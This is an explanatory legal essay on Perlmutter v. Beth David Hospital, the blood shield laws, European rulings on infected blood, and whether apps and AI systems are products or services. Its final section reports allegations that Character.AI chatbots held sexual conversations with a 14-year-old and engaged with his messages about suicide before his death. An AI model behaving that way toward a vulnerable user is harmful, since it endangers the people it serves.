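# Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital, Blood Shield Laws and Whether AI Is a Product or a Service

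## What did Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital decide?

In *Perlmutter v. Beth David Hospital* (1954), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, held by four votes to three that a hospital supplies a service, rather than selling blood, when it gives a patient a transfusion. Under the law of sales, the hospital would have been liable for infected blood however careful it had been. Because the court treated the transfusion as a service, the patient could recover only by proving carelessness. Many other courts followed, and most American states later wrote the result into laws known as blood shield statutes. Courts and legislatures now face a similar choice about whether a company that supplies an artificial intelligence (AI) system is supplying a product or a service.

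### Three kinds of liability for one unit of blood

Suppose a hospital gives a patient blood that carries a hepatitis virus, and the patient falls ill. The patient might sue on any of three grounds.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, and the injured person must prove the failure. Here the patient would have to show, for example, that the hospital accepted a donor with a known history of jaundice or skipped a test that careful hospitals ran. If no test existed and the hospital chose its donors sensibly, the negligence claim would fail.

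An implied warranty is a promise that courts read into a sale even if the seller never stated it, such as a promise that the goods are fit for the buyer's purpose. Infected blood breaks that promise. *Sale of Goods in Service-Predominated Transactions* (1968), a comment in the *Fordham Law Review*, explains that it is no defense for the seller to have been careful or unable to detect the defect. But warranty developed as part of the law of sales, and most courts at the time would not find a warranty without first finding a sale.

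Strict product liability is part of tort law, which covers civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. It applies to harm from a defective product and, in its pure form, requires no proof of fault. The patient could use it to sue a blood bank they had never dealt with, provided that blood counts as a product.

"Defective" has three meanings in this branch of law. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, sets out the definitions from the Third Restatement of Torts. (A Restatement is a summary of legal rules by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars; it binds no one until a court or legislature adopts it.)

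- A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes one unit differ from its intended design. The infected unit is an example, since the other units on the shelf may be sound. The maker is liable even after taking all possible care.
- A design defect is a flaw in the design itself, shared by every unit. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.
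- A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk. A supplier who knew that some units carried hepatitis and told neither doctors nor patients could face this claim.

Legal scholars have disagreed about the design of blood products. *Drug Designs Are Different* (Henderson and Twerski, 2001) describes George Conk's argument that manufacturers could have introduced heat treatment earlier and spared people with hemophilia from hepatitis. Conk thought patients lost their lawsuits because courts didn't ask about alternative designs. Henderson and Twerski, who were the reporters (lead drafters) of the Third Restatement, deny that requiring courts to ask would have changed the results.

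Only manufacturing defect claims impose liability fully without fault. Design and warning claims come close to negligence because they depend on which risks were foreseeable and which precautions were reasonable. When a careful supplier provides a single infected unit of blood, the outcome therefore depends on whether the blood is classified as a product or a service. The Third Restatement justifies strict liability for manufacturing defects partly on the ground that makers choose their level of quality control knowing that a predictable number of flawed units will get through. It also reasons that carelessness is often present but hard to prove, and that a maker can spread the cost of injuries across all buyers through the price.

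### The complaint

Gussie Perlmutter was a paying patient at Beth David Hospital. According to her complaint, she paid the hospital for room, board and the usual facilities and services, plus $60 for blood. The blood carried what the complaint called "jaundice viruses", and she contracted serum hepatitis, a liver infection spread through blood. She sought $50,000 under New York's Sales Act, which gave buyers of goods implied warranties that the goods were reasonably fit for the buyer's known purpose and of "merchantable quality".

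She did not allege negligence. Neither opinion gives her reason, but such a claim would have been difficult if nobody could detect the virus. New York hospitals were also immune from liability at the time for the medical acts of properly selected doctors and nurses.

The hospital moved to dismiss, arguing in effect that the law gave Perlmutter no remedy even if every fact in her complaint was true. The trial court denied the motion, and the intermediate appeals court unanimously affirmed before sending the question to the Court of Appeals. That court therefore ruled on the complaint alone, without testimony about how the hospital got the blood, what the $60 covered or what doctors knew about hepatitis.

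### Judge Fuld's majority opinion

Judge Stanley Fuld reasoned that when a patient bargains for treatment, the hospital agrees to provide both human skill and the physical materials of medicine to restore the patient's health. He considered this plainly a contract for services, and an indivisible one, so a court could not treat the medicines, drugs or blood as separate purchases. Ownership of some materials does pass to the patient during treatment, but not every transfer of property is a sale. Fuld wrote that the Sales Act does not apply where service predominates and the transfer is only incidental.

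He supported this with cases from other trades. Courts had treated a contract to paint a picture as one for work and labor, although the customer ends up owning the canvas. They had found no sale of gravel in a contract to build a highway, even where the contract set a price for the gravel. In a tax case, the Illinois Supreme Court had held that an optometrist who supplies eyeglasses is not in the business of selling goods.

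*Implied Warranty in Service Transaction* (1971), a comment in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, argues that these precedents are weak because none arose under the Sales Act and each involved labor meant to turn materials into something made to order. A hospital does not make blood in that way. The criticism is fair but limited, since Fuld needed the cases only for the general point that property can be transferred without a sale.

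The court found that the main object of Perlmutter's stay was care and treatment. She had bargained "not for blood — or iodine or bandages" but for the hospital's staff and facilities, and for whatever treatment the staff thought advisable. The blood was a "very secondary adjunct" to that care. It made no difference that a doctor might give the treatment while the hospital supplied the blood, because the court had to judge the transaction as a whole. Perlmutter's claim in the complaint that the hospital "sold" her the blood didn't help her either, because the court had to judge the complaint by the facts it alleged, not the words used to describe them.

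The same court's earlier decision in *Temple v. Keeler* was an awkward precedent. It held that a customer who orders, eats and pays for a restaurant meal has bought goods, although the restaurant also cooks and serves the food. Fuld answered that people go to a restaurant to buy food, whereas a patient enters a hospital for a course of treatment "in the hope of being cured".

The *Fordham* comment calls this distinction a "mere technical fiction" because nobody buys anything as an end in itself. Diners and patients both have some further purpose in wanting food or blood. This exposes a weakness in any test based on purpose, since the result depends on how broadly a judge describes what the customer wanted. But the comment passes over the fact that a diner picks a dish from a menu, while a patient usually leaves it to the staff to decide whether blood is needed at all.

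Fuld also argued from policy that if the transfusion were a sale, the hospital would be liable "virtually, as an insurer" for any harm from bad blood, no matter how careful it had been. Citing medical publications, he noted that the virus could not be detected in a donor's blood and that there was no practical way to treat the blood to remove the danger. But he did not rest the ruling on that fact. "Whether that is so or not," he continued, a sale would bring liability without fault. He reasoned that healing often requires balancing risks, and that an institution trying to help a patient should not have to pay where nobody was at fault.

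The argument about detection would lose its force once a good test existed. Fuld's rule, which rests on the argument about healing, would still apply, and it also covers drugs and bandages whose defects a hospital could easily find. A Florida appeals court nevertheless concluded in 1966, in a passage quoted in the *Fordham* comment, that the inability to detect or remove the virus was the real factor behind decisions of this kind. According to the 1971 comment, many commentators instead thought the judges wanted to preserve what was left of charitable immunity, the old doctrine that shielded charitable hospitals from suits by their patients.

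### Judge Froessel's dissent

Judge Charles Froessel, joined by Judges Conway and Dye, thought the majority had rewritten the complaint. He read it as a suit over the sale of bad blood, not its injection, for $60 charged separately from Perlmutter's room and the hospital's services. The Sales Act defined a sale as an agreement to transfer property in goods for a price, and the court had earlier held that the Act's implied warranties applied to all sales. On a motion to dismiss, judges must accept the facts alleged and draw reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor, so Froessel would have let her try to prove that a sale took place.

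He also denied that the contract was indivisible. New York courts had long separated a hospital's medical acts from its administrative ones, even when the same person performed both. They had excused hospitals for the mistakes of carefully selected staff, but had never extended that protection to bad physical material. Froessel cited cases about an impure morphine solution, a defective hot water bag and a defective chair. These cases show that judges could separate the materials from the skill, but not that a hospital sells its materials, because they concerned a hospital's immunity for its medical staff's mistakes rather than the scope of the Sales Act.

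Froessel also saw no authority for extending that immunity against the words of a statute, particularly when the majority conceded that Perlmutter might still sue for negligence. Judges had created the immunity, and it had "sometimes worked great hardship". It rested on the idea that doctors and nurses act on their own responsibility, but no doctor or nurse had any part in the alleged sale. The hospital could seek reimbursement from the Blood Transfusion Association, which was already in the case as a third-party defendant. Froessel could find no logical difference, "at least as a matter of pleading", between blood and the goods in the restaurant precedent and in similar rulings about drugstore ice cream and drugs.

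Froessel's sharpest complaint was that the medical reports Fuld cited were not in the record and neither side had mentioned them in its briefs. Perlmutter had no chance to answer them, and the dismissal ensured that she never would. Fuld's "whether that is so or not" partly answers this complaint, because the holding does not formally depend on the reports. But the reports made the policy argument persuasive, and the 1971 comment agrees with Froessel that courts are unwise to treat changing medical knowledge as settled.

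The separate price evidently worried hospitals' advisers too. According to the 1971 comment, the American Medical Association's legal staff suggested in 1957 that hospitals stop listing blood separately on the bill.

### The predominant-purpose test

Fuld's method is an early example of what lawyers now call the predominant-purpose test, in which a court classifies the whole of a mixed goods-and-services transaction by its main purpose. Courts soon applied the method outside medicine. The *Fordham* comment accepts that protecting hospitals was just, but objects to courts citing *Perlmutter* in ordinary commercial disputes. One New York court held that building a swimming pool was not a sale, so the buyer had no warranty.

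According to Elvy (2023), *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection*, most courts came to use the test under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the model statute that replaced the Sales Act. Judges look at the contract's wording, the parties' reasons for making it, the relative cost of the goods and the services, and the nature of the seller's business. No single factor is decisive, so results are hard to predict.

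The test also classifies the whole contract as either a sale or a service. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Proposes Adoption of 2022 UCC Amendments for Hybrid Transactions* gives the example of an air conditioning system whose installation costs more than the equipment. Under the test, the buyer gets no UCC warranty even on the equipment. Pennsylvania's highest court avoided this result in 1970, in *Hoffman v. Misericordia Hospital*, another case about hepatitis from a transfusion. It declined to follow *Perlmutter* and held that the law did not prevent warranties from attaching to a contract for services.

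New York has since changed the rule by statute. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the uniform commercial code* (2025), when goods are the lesser part of a "hybrid transaction", the UCC provisions that relate primarily to the goods still apply to them. The governor signed the bill on December 5, 2025 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025), and it took effect in the first week of June 2026 (Herrick, *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect*, 2026). The statute removes much of the all-or-nothing effect, but it does not clearly overrule Fuld, because a hybrid transaction must include a sale of goods and Fuld concluded that the hospital had made no sale at all.

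### What the court left open, and the later law of products

The court decided one claim, for breach of implied warranty under the Sales Act. Fuld wrote that the ruling "leaves untouched" any liability for negligence. The ruling also didn't cover express promises. In 1961 a New York trial court let a patient proceed on an allegation that a hospital had expressly warranted its blood. Some courts applied *Perlmutter* only to hospitals, and in Florida patients could recover from a blood bank.

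The court also did not consider strict product liability, which took its modern form only in 1965, with section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts. LSU Law's *Health Care Products* reproduces the section, which makes a commercial seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable for the physical harm it causes, even if the seller took all possible care and the injured person bought nothing from the seller. Perlmutter's difficulty in proving that the hospital sold her the blood might therefore have mattered less a decade later.

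The distinction between goods and services still mattered when claims moved from contract to tort, however, because section 402A covers only products. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (1972) explained that if blood is a product, a patient can sue under both warranty and strict liability, and that the usual question is whether blood is instead part of the hospital's services. Section 402A did not answer that question, and the Supreme Court of South Carolina (1989) later observed that the Restatement's comments do not indicate whether blood is a product.

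Section 19(a) of the Third Restatement, published in 1998, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as real property and electricity, count as products when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Under subsection (b), services "are not products", even when supplied commercially. Subsection (c) uses different wording for human blood and human tissue, which "are not subject to the rules of this Restatement".

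Section 19 excludes services, but not blood, from the definition of "product", although the Congressional Research Service (2014) summarizes it as excluding both. If the drafters had thought that supplying blood was simply a service, subsection (b) would have been enough and subsection (c) would have been unnecessary.

According to the official comment, as Steenson reports it, blood and tissue meet the requirements of subsection (a), and subsection (c) excludes them for reasons of policy, so the separate clause is more than caution by the drafters. Suppliers remain liable for negligence. The Third Restatement thus reaches much the same practical result as Fuld without his premise, because it treats blood as something that would ordinarily be a product but exempts it.

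## What did the blood shield laws protect, and what were their effects?

In 1955, the year after *Perlmutter*, California became the first state to declare by statute (section 1606 of its Health and Safety Code) that supplying blood for transfusion is a service and not a sale. In *McDonald v. Sacramento Medical Foundation Blood Bank* (1976), the California Court of Appeal described the law as a direct result of the New York ruling and counted 42 other states that had followed. In *Miles Labs., Inc. v. Doe* (1989), the Court of Appeals of Maryland put the total at 48. Morgan (1992), in *The Legal Liability of Blood Donor Services and Transfusion Providers*, counted 49 and cited a statute for every state except New Jersey. Courts there had rejected patients' claims without a statute, for the policy reasons given in *Perlmutter*.

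The statutes generally leave patients to prove negligence, but they differ in the diseases, materials and suppliers they cover.

### How legislatures worded the shield

Four states show the range:

- California's section 1606 classifies the supply of blood and blood products for transfusion as a service "for all purposes whatsoever". It names no disease and no type of legal claim.
- The Arizona Legislature's *Definition of blood services* uses similar language, but only "as to the transmission of serum hepatitis". On its terms it does not cover other infections.
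- The Hawaii State Legislature's *Exemption from strict liability* (1971) does without the service label. It exempts anyone who obtains, prepares or transfuses blood, tissue or organs from liability, except for negligence or willful misconduct.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Limitation of liability* calls the supply a service, whether or not anyone pays for it, and adds that neither warranties nor strict tort liability apply.

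If a statute only calls blood a service, a court might still impose strict liability by extending it to services. The plaintiff in *McDonald* made this argument. His wife had died of serum hepatitis three months after a routine hysterectomy in 1970. A law review article supported him, partly because California's legislature had failed to pass a 1971 bill that would have explicitly barred strict liability and warranty claims. The court thought the failed bill proved little. In its view, the legislature had plainly meant to adopt the *Perlmutter* rule, and even critics of that rule accepted that strict liability should not apply to true services.

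In 1989, the Supreme Court of South Carolina closed a similar gap in its state's statute, which called transfusion a medical service but excluded only implied warranties. The court read the statute as barring strict liability as well. In both states, judges took the word "service" to mean that the legislature had decided against liability without fault. Hawaii's legislature stated that decision directly, so its courts don't need to ask whether there was a sale.

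### Courts that called blood a product

Mae Russell contracted serum hepatitis after a transfusion in a Florida hospital in 1963. She sued the blood bank, not the hospital, alleging that the bank had sold her the blood in a separate transaction. The trial judge dismissed her complaint, citing the law of other states. The District Court of Appeal of Florida reversed the dismissal in *Russell v. Community Blood Bank, Inc.* (1966). It accepted that a hospital might supply blood merely as part of its care, but would not say the same of the organization that collects and distributes the blood.

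The distinction fits Judge Fuld's test of what the patient mainly bargained for. A blood bank does not treat the patient, so the blood it supplies is not incidental to treatment. Courts in Minnesota and Arizona had nevertheless protected blood banks. According to the District Court of Appeal, such decisions relied on the difficulty of detecting the virus, the suppliers' noncommercial character and the patient's trust in a doctor's judgment. Those may be good reasons to spare a blood bank from strict liability, but they do not show that it isn't selling blood.

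The Florida judges then tried a compromise in which the blood bank would not be liable if it proved that nobody could have detected or removed the virus. In *Community Blood Bank, Inc. v. Russell* (1967), the Supreme Court of Florida let Russell's case go ahead but struck out the compromise as premature, because no court had yet heard evidence about detection. Justice Roberts, joined by two colleagues, would have rejected it outright. Sellers of canned meat and clams were liable for contamination they could not discover without making the food unfit to sell, and he saw no reason to treat blood differently. He preferred to spread the losses among everyone who benefited from the blood bank, and thought only the legislature should create an exemption.

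Florida's legislature classified blood as a service in 1969. In *Rostocki v. Southwest Florida Blood Bank, Inc.* (1973), the Supreme Court of Florida adopted Roberts's reasoning for a case that had arisen before the statute, while acknowledging that the law had since changed. A Florida appeals court had given more weight to the supplier's role than to its name in *Mercy Hospital, Inc. v. Benitez* (1972), holding that a hospital had sold blood to a patient because the blood came from the hospital's own blood bank.

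In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court went further, applying strict liability to an ordinary hospital transfusion. It held that blood is a product and that a hospital charging for it is in the business of selling it. The hospital could not defend itself by showing that the hepatitis virus was undetectable, even in theory, because allowing that defense would make the standard negligence rather than strict liability. As in *Perlmutter*, the court ruled only on the complaint, so it did not find that the blood had infected Frances Cunningham. TIME, in *Medicine: Sweating Blood*, reported that her case had alarmed hospitals. More than 20,000 Americans had contracted serum hepatitis in the previous five years, many of them from transfusions.

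Illinois passed its shield law the next year. The Illinois Supreme Court, in *Advincula v. United Blood Services* (1996), described it as a response to *Cunningham*. In its *Declaration of public policy*, the General Assembly justified the law on the grounds that liability without fault inhibits sound medical judgment and restricts the availability of scientific knowledge, skills and materials. Legislators at first made the protection temporary. In 1973 they extended it to July 1976, and it still applied to a transfusion in 1984.

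### How the shield widened

New York's legislature declared in 1971 that collecting, storing and using blood for treatment is a public health service. In *Jennings v. Roosevelt Hospital, New York Blood Center, Inc.*, Judge George Starke ruled on claims by a patient who had received transfusions in 1970, before the statute. The patient argued that *Perlmutter* protected only hospitals, and that the statute, if it applied at all, affected only warranty claims. Starke dismissed the warranty and strict liability claims against the hospital and three blood banks. He noted that Fuld had spoken of protecting an "institution or agency" that tries to help a patient, and he took "agency" to include a blood bank. He also thought that a trial judge should not create a new form of liability that contradicted the state's declared policy. But his argument that suppliers should not act as insurers depended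 in part on medicine having no means of detecting the virus or removing the danger.

In Maryland, the shield came to cover HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, through a 1986 amendment. The original 1971 statute protected suppliers only from claims over the virus of serum hepatitis. Legislators had considered a bill covering all transfusions but narrowed it before passage. In 1986 they removed the reference to hepatitis, called the supply of blood a service and barred strict liability and implied warranty claims generally. A committee report warned that unlimited liability and a tightening insurance market threatened the Red Cross's ability to supply blood.

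Regulators licensed a blood test for HIV antibodies in March 1985, more than a year before the amendment took effect. The Court of Appeals of Maryland later held that the amendment did not apply to earlier infections. The legislature had therefore broadened the shield for a period when suppliers could already test for the virus, so undetectable infection can't have been the whole reason for the change.

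The case that raised this question also involved a commercial manufacturer, Miles Laboratories. A woman identified in court papers as Jane Doe received Miles's clotting product, Konyne, after giving birth in 1983 and was later diagnosed with HIV. The court held that neither version of the statute protected Miles, and that Miles had sold a product because it supplied Konyne to hospitals and took no part in patients' care. Doe's strict liability claim still failed under comment k to section 402A of the Second Restatement, which exempts useful but "unavoidably unsafe" products if the maker prepares them properly and gives proper warnings.

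Judges disagreed about whether comment k should cover infected blood. Roberts in Florida, like the Illinois court in *Cunningham*, had confined it to products that carry a risk even when they are pure, which would include a drug with a known side effect but not a contaminated unit of blood. The Maryland court instead followed decisions that stressed the need for blood, the lack of a substitute and the state of science at the time. Under its approach, a manufacturer that was a seller and fell outside the shield could still escape strict liability.

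Shield laws now cover much more than blood. The Michigan Legislature's *Public Health Code* (1978) covers "human and artificial tissues". In *Milovich v. Aziyo Biologics* (2025), a patient alleged that a spinal implant made from processed human bone had given him tuberculosis. Oregon's statute provides only that supplying body parts for transplant is not a sales transaction covered by an implied warranty. Jacobson, a Reed Smith lawyer who welcomed the ruling, reports that the federal court dismissed the strict liability claim as well, because Oregon courts had held that such claims require a sale. The bone was more heavily processed than blood and the supplier operated for profit, but neither fact changed the result, although some states protect only nonprofits.

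Boranian (2024) describes a similar Illinois case in which the patient pointed out that federal health agencies call the bone material a "product". This argument is weaker than it sounds because Illinois classifies the supply as a service specifically "for purposes of liability in tort or contract", and a regulator can use a different label for another purpose.

Williams (2005), in *Patient Safety or Profit*, argues that legislatures never considered a large commercial tissue industry. When states passed most of these laws, tissue banks were generally small nonprofits serving local hospitals. By the early 2000s, many were passing tissue to commercial processors. The number of tissue products transplanted each year rose from 350,000 in 1990 to more than 800,000 in 2002. In 2001, federal inspectors found that 58 tissue banks were accredited and 90 were not. Williams would make tissue banks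 strictly liable but treat community blood collection differently.

### What negligence claims could achieve

Blood shield laws still allowed negligence claims, but these were hard to win. In February 1984 United Blood Services, a nonprofit, collected HIV-infected blood at a Chicago church. Ronaldo Advincula received it during heart surgery and died about four years later. His widow argued that the blood bank should have asked donors directly about their sexual practices and used a surrogate test, which looks for another marker common among people with the infection. Surrogate tests detected between 66% and 88% of infected donors, with a false positive rate of 5%. But only one volunteer blood bank in the country was using such a test at the time, and only as an experiment.

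The trial judge told the jury to decide for itself what a reasonably careful blood bank would have done, and the jury awarded $2.14 million. The Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that the shield law requires a blood bank to meet professional standards, which a plaintiff normally has to establish through expert testimony.

*Strict Liability, Negligence and the Standard of Care for Transfusion-Transmitted Disease* (Miller, 1994) describes this as a general problem for patients. Blood suppliers follow standards set by their own industry associations, so a patient can rarely show that a supplier failed to meet them. Patients with HIV must also prove that their infection came from the blood rather than from sexual contact or drug use, while the suppliers hold most of the records and expertise.

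Some patients could still sue for negligence. The case notes to Hawaii's statute describe a man with hemophilia whose clotting product exposed him to HIV. The court barred his strict liability claim but allowed a negligence claim under a market-share theory, which apportions responsibility among manufacturers when nobody can identify which one made the harmful product.

### Blood supply and safety

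The argument for the shield is that patients need blood to survive, and suppliers might charge much more or stop supplying it if they were liable for infections they could not detect. The *McDonald* court added that most of the usual reasons for strict liability do not apply to blood. It saw no sign that negligence was often present but hard to prove. The best hepatitis test was at most 65% effective, so liability would not make blood safer, and patients had no safer substitute. Only the aim of spreading losses favored the plaintiff.

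The court's argument is weak on safety because it asked whether suppliers could eliminate the risk, when liability might also encourage them to reduce it. In *Hoder v. Sayet* (1967), a Florida appeals court had observed that careful screening of donors might greatly lower the risk even if nobody could detect the virus in blood once it was drawn. California's own legislature required hepatitis testing from 1975 and closely restricted the use of paid donors from 1977.

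Such measures appear to have reduced infections. According to Miller, 33% of people who received transfusions in the 1960s contracted hepatitis. Testing donors for hepatitis B reduced the rate to 15%, and ending the use of paid donors lowered it to 3–4%. Because these rates come from different periods rather than a controlled comparison of paid and volunteer blood, other changes in medical practice may account for part of the fall. Still, recruiting different donors required no new test. *McDonald*, which called the risk relatively minor, relied on an average of 2.8% across 14 metropolitan areas.

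The makers of clotting products kept relying on paid donors. Williams writes that until the early 1980s many plasma centers operated in places such as prisons, where hepatitis was common. Miller writes that between 50% and 80% of people with hemophilia showed signs of past hepatitis infection. Of the 100,777 people reported to have died from AIDS in the United States between 1981 and 1990, 1,019 had been infected through clotting products and 2,943 through transfusions. In Britain, Lord Morris of Manchester told the House of Lords (2001) that 1,200 people with hemophilia had contracted HIV and that 900 of them had died.

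Williams argues that the shield laws and weak regulation together gave plasma companies too little reason to put patients' safety first. George Conk's claim that manufacturers could have introduced heat treatment earlier supports this argument. Both are arguments about incentives, and the national infection figures cannot show how much difference the statutes made. The British infections don't show this either, because Britain had no strict product liability statute until 1987.

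Although states adopted their shields at different times, the laws' effects are hard to measure by comparing infection rates and blood supplies before and after each one. Suppliers worked across state lines; United Blood Services alone ran 20 centers in 19 states. Patients outside a statute's reach often lost under *Perlmutter* or comment k, so adopting a shield may have changed little in practice. The claim about supply is equally hard to test because Florida and Illinois had only short periods of strict liability before their legislatures intervened. No record of the 1971 Illinois debate is available to show what evidence of shortages legislators had.

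Blood tests reduced the risk of infection more clearly than they changed the law. A test for hepatitis C became available in 1989. By 1994, on Miller's figures, the chance of infection per unit of blood was about 1 in 68,000 for HIV and 1 in 200,000 for hepatitis B. Some infected units still went undetected because the HIV test detects antibodies, which the body does not produce immediately. Morgan notes that most HIV lawsuits concerned transfusions before March 1985. A few states protect suppliers only against defects that nobody can detect, so better tests automatically narrow the shield there. In other states the shield remains in place, but a supplier that skips a standard test can be sued for negligence.

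### Infected blood under European law

By contrast, a 1985 European directive made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and Britain implemented it through the Consumer Protection Act 1987. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), in the Queen's Bench Division, Mr Justice Burton applied the Act to blood that carried hepatitis C. The case concerned 114 claimants infected from March 1988 onward, according to Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*.

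In *A v National Blood Authority*, Burton held that the infected blood was defective because it was not as safe as consumers could properly expect. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that he refused to consider whether the risk was avoidable. He also rejected the "development risks" defense, which protects producers from liability for dangers that science could not yet reveal, because suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they could not tell which units did. The government told the House of Lords in April 2001 that it would not seek leave to appeal.

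Burton held that knowledge of the general risk defeated the defense, but American courts applying comment k had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same facts. In a Colorado decision that the Court of Appeals of Maryland discussed at length, the supplier had to show that the general risk was known in order to use the defense.

The European Court of Justice case *Henning Veedfald v Århus Amtskommune* (2001) arose when a Danish hospital was preparing a donated kidney for transplant and a defective flushing fluid blocked an artery, making the kidney unusable. Another hospital under the same public owner had made the fluid. The owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation and had no economic purpose in making it. The court rejected both defenses, and Litigation Letter's *Public Funding No Defence To Defective Product Liability* notes that it made no difference that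 taxpayers funded the whole treatment.

*Veedfald* separates the material from the medical care around it, much as Judge Froessel had wanted to do in *Perlmutter*. The ruling concerned a hospital owner that was responsible for making the fluid as well as using it, and it created no general liability for hospital services, according to Agence Europe's *Hospitals must compensate patients victims of the use of defective products* (2001).

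## Are AI systems being treated as products or as services?

American courts have not settled the question. Since 2023, a growing number of trial judges have allowed product liability claims over apps and, in one prominent case, over a chatbot. Other judges have refused. Nearly all of these rulings came before the courts had heard evidence. European Union legislation now treats AI systems as products, and American lawmakers have introduced bills that would do the same.

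### Why software stayed outside product liability

Blood is a physical object, so the judges in the blood cases argued mainly about whether anyone had sold it. With software, courts also doubted whether something intangible could be a product.

Sanchez (2025), in *Are Apps Products?*, traces this doubt to the Second Restatement. Section 402A did not define "product", but its official comment listed examples such as cars, tires, chairs and insecticide. Because every example was physical, courts inferred that strict liability covered only physical things.

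Courts also refused to impose strict liability for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case about a guide to wild mushrooms, a federal appeals court held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product. It suggested in passing that software might be different if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". In 2002 another federal appeals court rejected claims that violent video games, films and websites had led a gunman to kill three high school students. The judges accepted that a manufacturer would be strictly liable for a video cassette that exploded, but not for the effect of the film on it. A federal judge in California reasoned similarly in 2022 about a family's claim that a Netflix series had caused a girl's suicide, writing that "without the content, there would be no claim".

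McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) write in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that courts generally resolved disputes over software under the agreements that users must accept before using it. In contract disputes, software could count as goods. Sanchez cites federal appeals decisions from 1979 and 1985 that treated contracts for business computer systems as sales of goods under the UCC. A company with a faulty system might therefore have a warranty claim, even though a person injured by an app had no strict liability claim.

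Some courts gave a further reason that closely resembles Judge Fuld's. In 2020 a California judge dismissed product liability claims against Uber by people who said fake drivers had assaulted them. The judge in effect applied the predominant-purpose test, reasoning that customers used the app to get a ride and that a ride is a service.

The Third Restatement allowed a different result, because intangible things can be products if people distribute and use them much like physical goods. Most of the recent rulings depend on how judges make that comparison.

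### Judging each feature or the whole app

The most influential ruling came in 2023, in federal litigation over claims that social media companies had designed their platforms to be addictive and harmed children. The companies argued that they supplied services. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked whether each feature that the plaintiffs called defective resembled physical property, declining to classify each platform as a whole. She found that parental controls, age verification and limits on screen time all did. Segura and Lanphear, lawyers who defend companies in product liability cases, report that she found a physical counterpart for every feature she analyzed.

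Under this method, plaintiffs must identify the part of the software that harmed them, and the court doesn't have to classify the platform as a whole. But the method depends on finding a physical counterpart, and Sanchez argues that software can be distributed and used like a consumer product without having one. She would treat any app or feature as a product if its interface or user experience is intended for consumers. Her test would be easier to apply, but it would cover almost every consumer chatbot, including those that deliver what customers would ordinarily call a service.

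In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a federal court in Florida considered a dating app as a whole and held that it was a product because the company had designed it, marketed it to the public and distributed it for profit. Segura and Lanphear note that the court also relied on the purpose of strict liability, which is to place the cost of an injury on whoever can best prevent it. Under this approach, the plaintiff does not need to compare individual features with physical objects.

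In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), by contrast, a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook connects its users and is therefore "more akin to a service than a product". But McWaters and Stubblefield point out that the judge did not consider whether Facebook's recommendation algorithms or newsfeeds might be products. A court could therefore agree with *Jacobs* about the platform and still follow Gonzalez Rogers on particular features.

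Courts have also disagreed about Snapchat. One federal judge found it "more like a service than a product", but a California state judge let product claims proceed in *Neville v. Snap*, in which families alleged that the app had become a drug market where minors bought the fentanyl that killed them. The California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy", according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In New York, where *Perlmutter* arose, a court refused in June 2025 to dismiss product liability claims over social media algorithms that had allegedly targeted a minor with harmful content.

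These rulings carry limited authority. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), a California judge tentatively allowed a product claim over the Uber app but noted that a written trial court ruling sets no precedent. Sanchez found in late 2025 that no American appeals court had directly decided whether consumer software is a product.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for negligence to a young woman, known in court as K.G.M., over the addictive design of their platforms. The jury did not decide whether the platforms were defective products because, according to SCOCAblog, the court had already held that social media platforms are services.

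That court reasoned that platforms are intangible and that people use them too differently for the usual tests of defective design to work. It compared applying product liability to fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". The court thought negligence was more flexible and better suited to new technology.

SCOCAblog objects that this confuses what a user sees with what the company built. Two people may see different posts, but the same scrolling, notification and recommendation systems deliver them. This answers the point about varied use fairly well for claims about features that work the same way for everyone. It is less persuasive for a feature that adapts to each person, since the feature may behave dangerously with one user and not another.

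The verdict shows that plaintiffs can win a case about harmful software even when the court calls the software a service. But they have to prove carelessness, as patients do under the blood shield laws. K.G.M. persuaded the jury that the companies had been careless, but a plaintiff with weaker evidence of what a company knew might lose.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The leading ruling on a chatbot came from a federal court in Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots called Characters. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, users had created millions of Characters, which imitated parents, girlfriends and people from television shows. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, allegedly became obsessed with the app and sent its chatbots messages about suicide before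 taking his own life. In October 2024, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google.

She alleged that the app was defectively designed and inherently dangerous to its users, and that the company should be strictly liable. Her other claims included failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The company moved to dismiss. It argued that Character.AI was a service because software is not a tangible good, and that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote.

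On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She recognized that some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, while others concerned the company's design choices, including inadequate checks on users' ages. She held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that she let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was protected speech.

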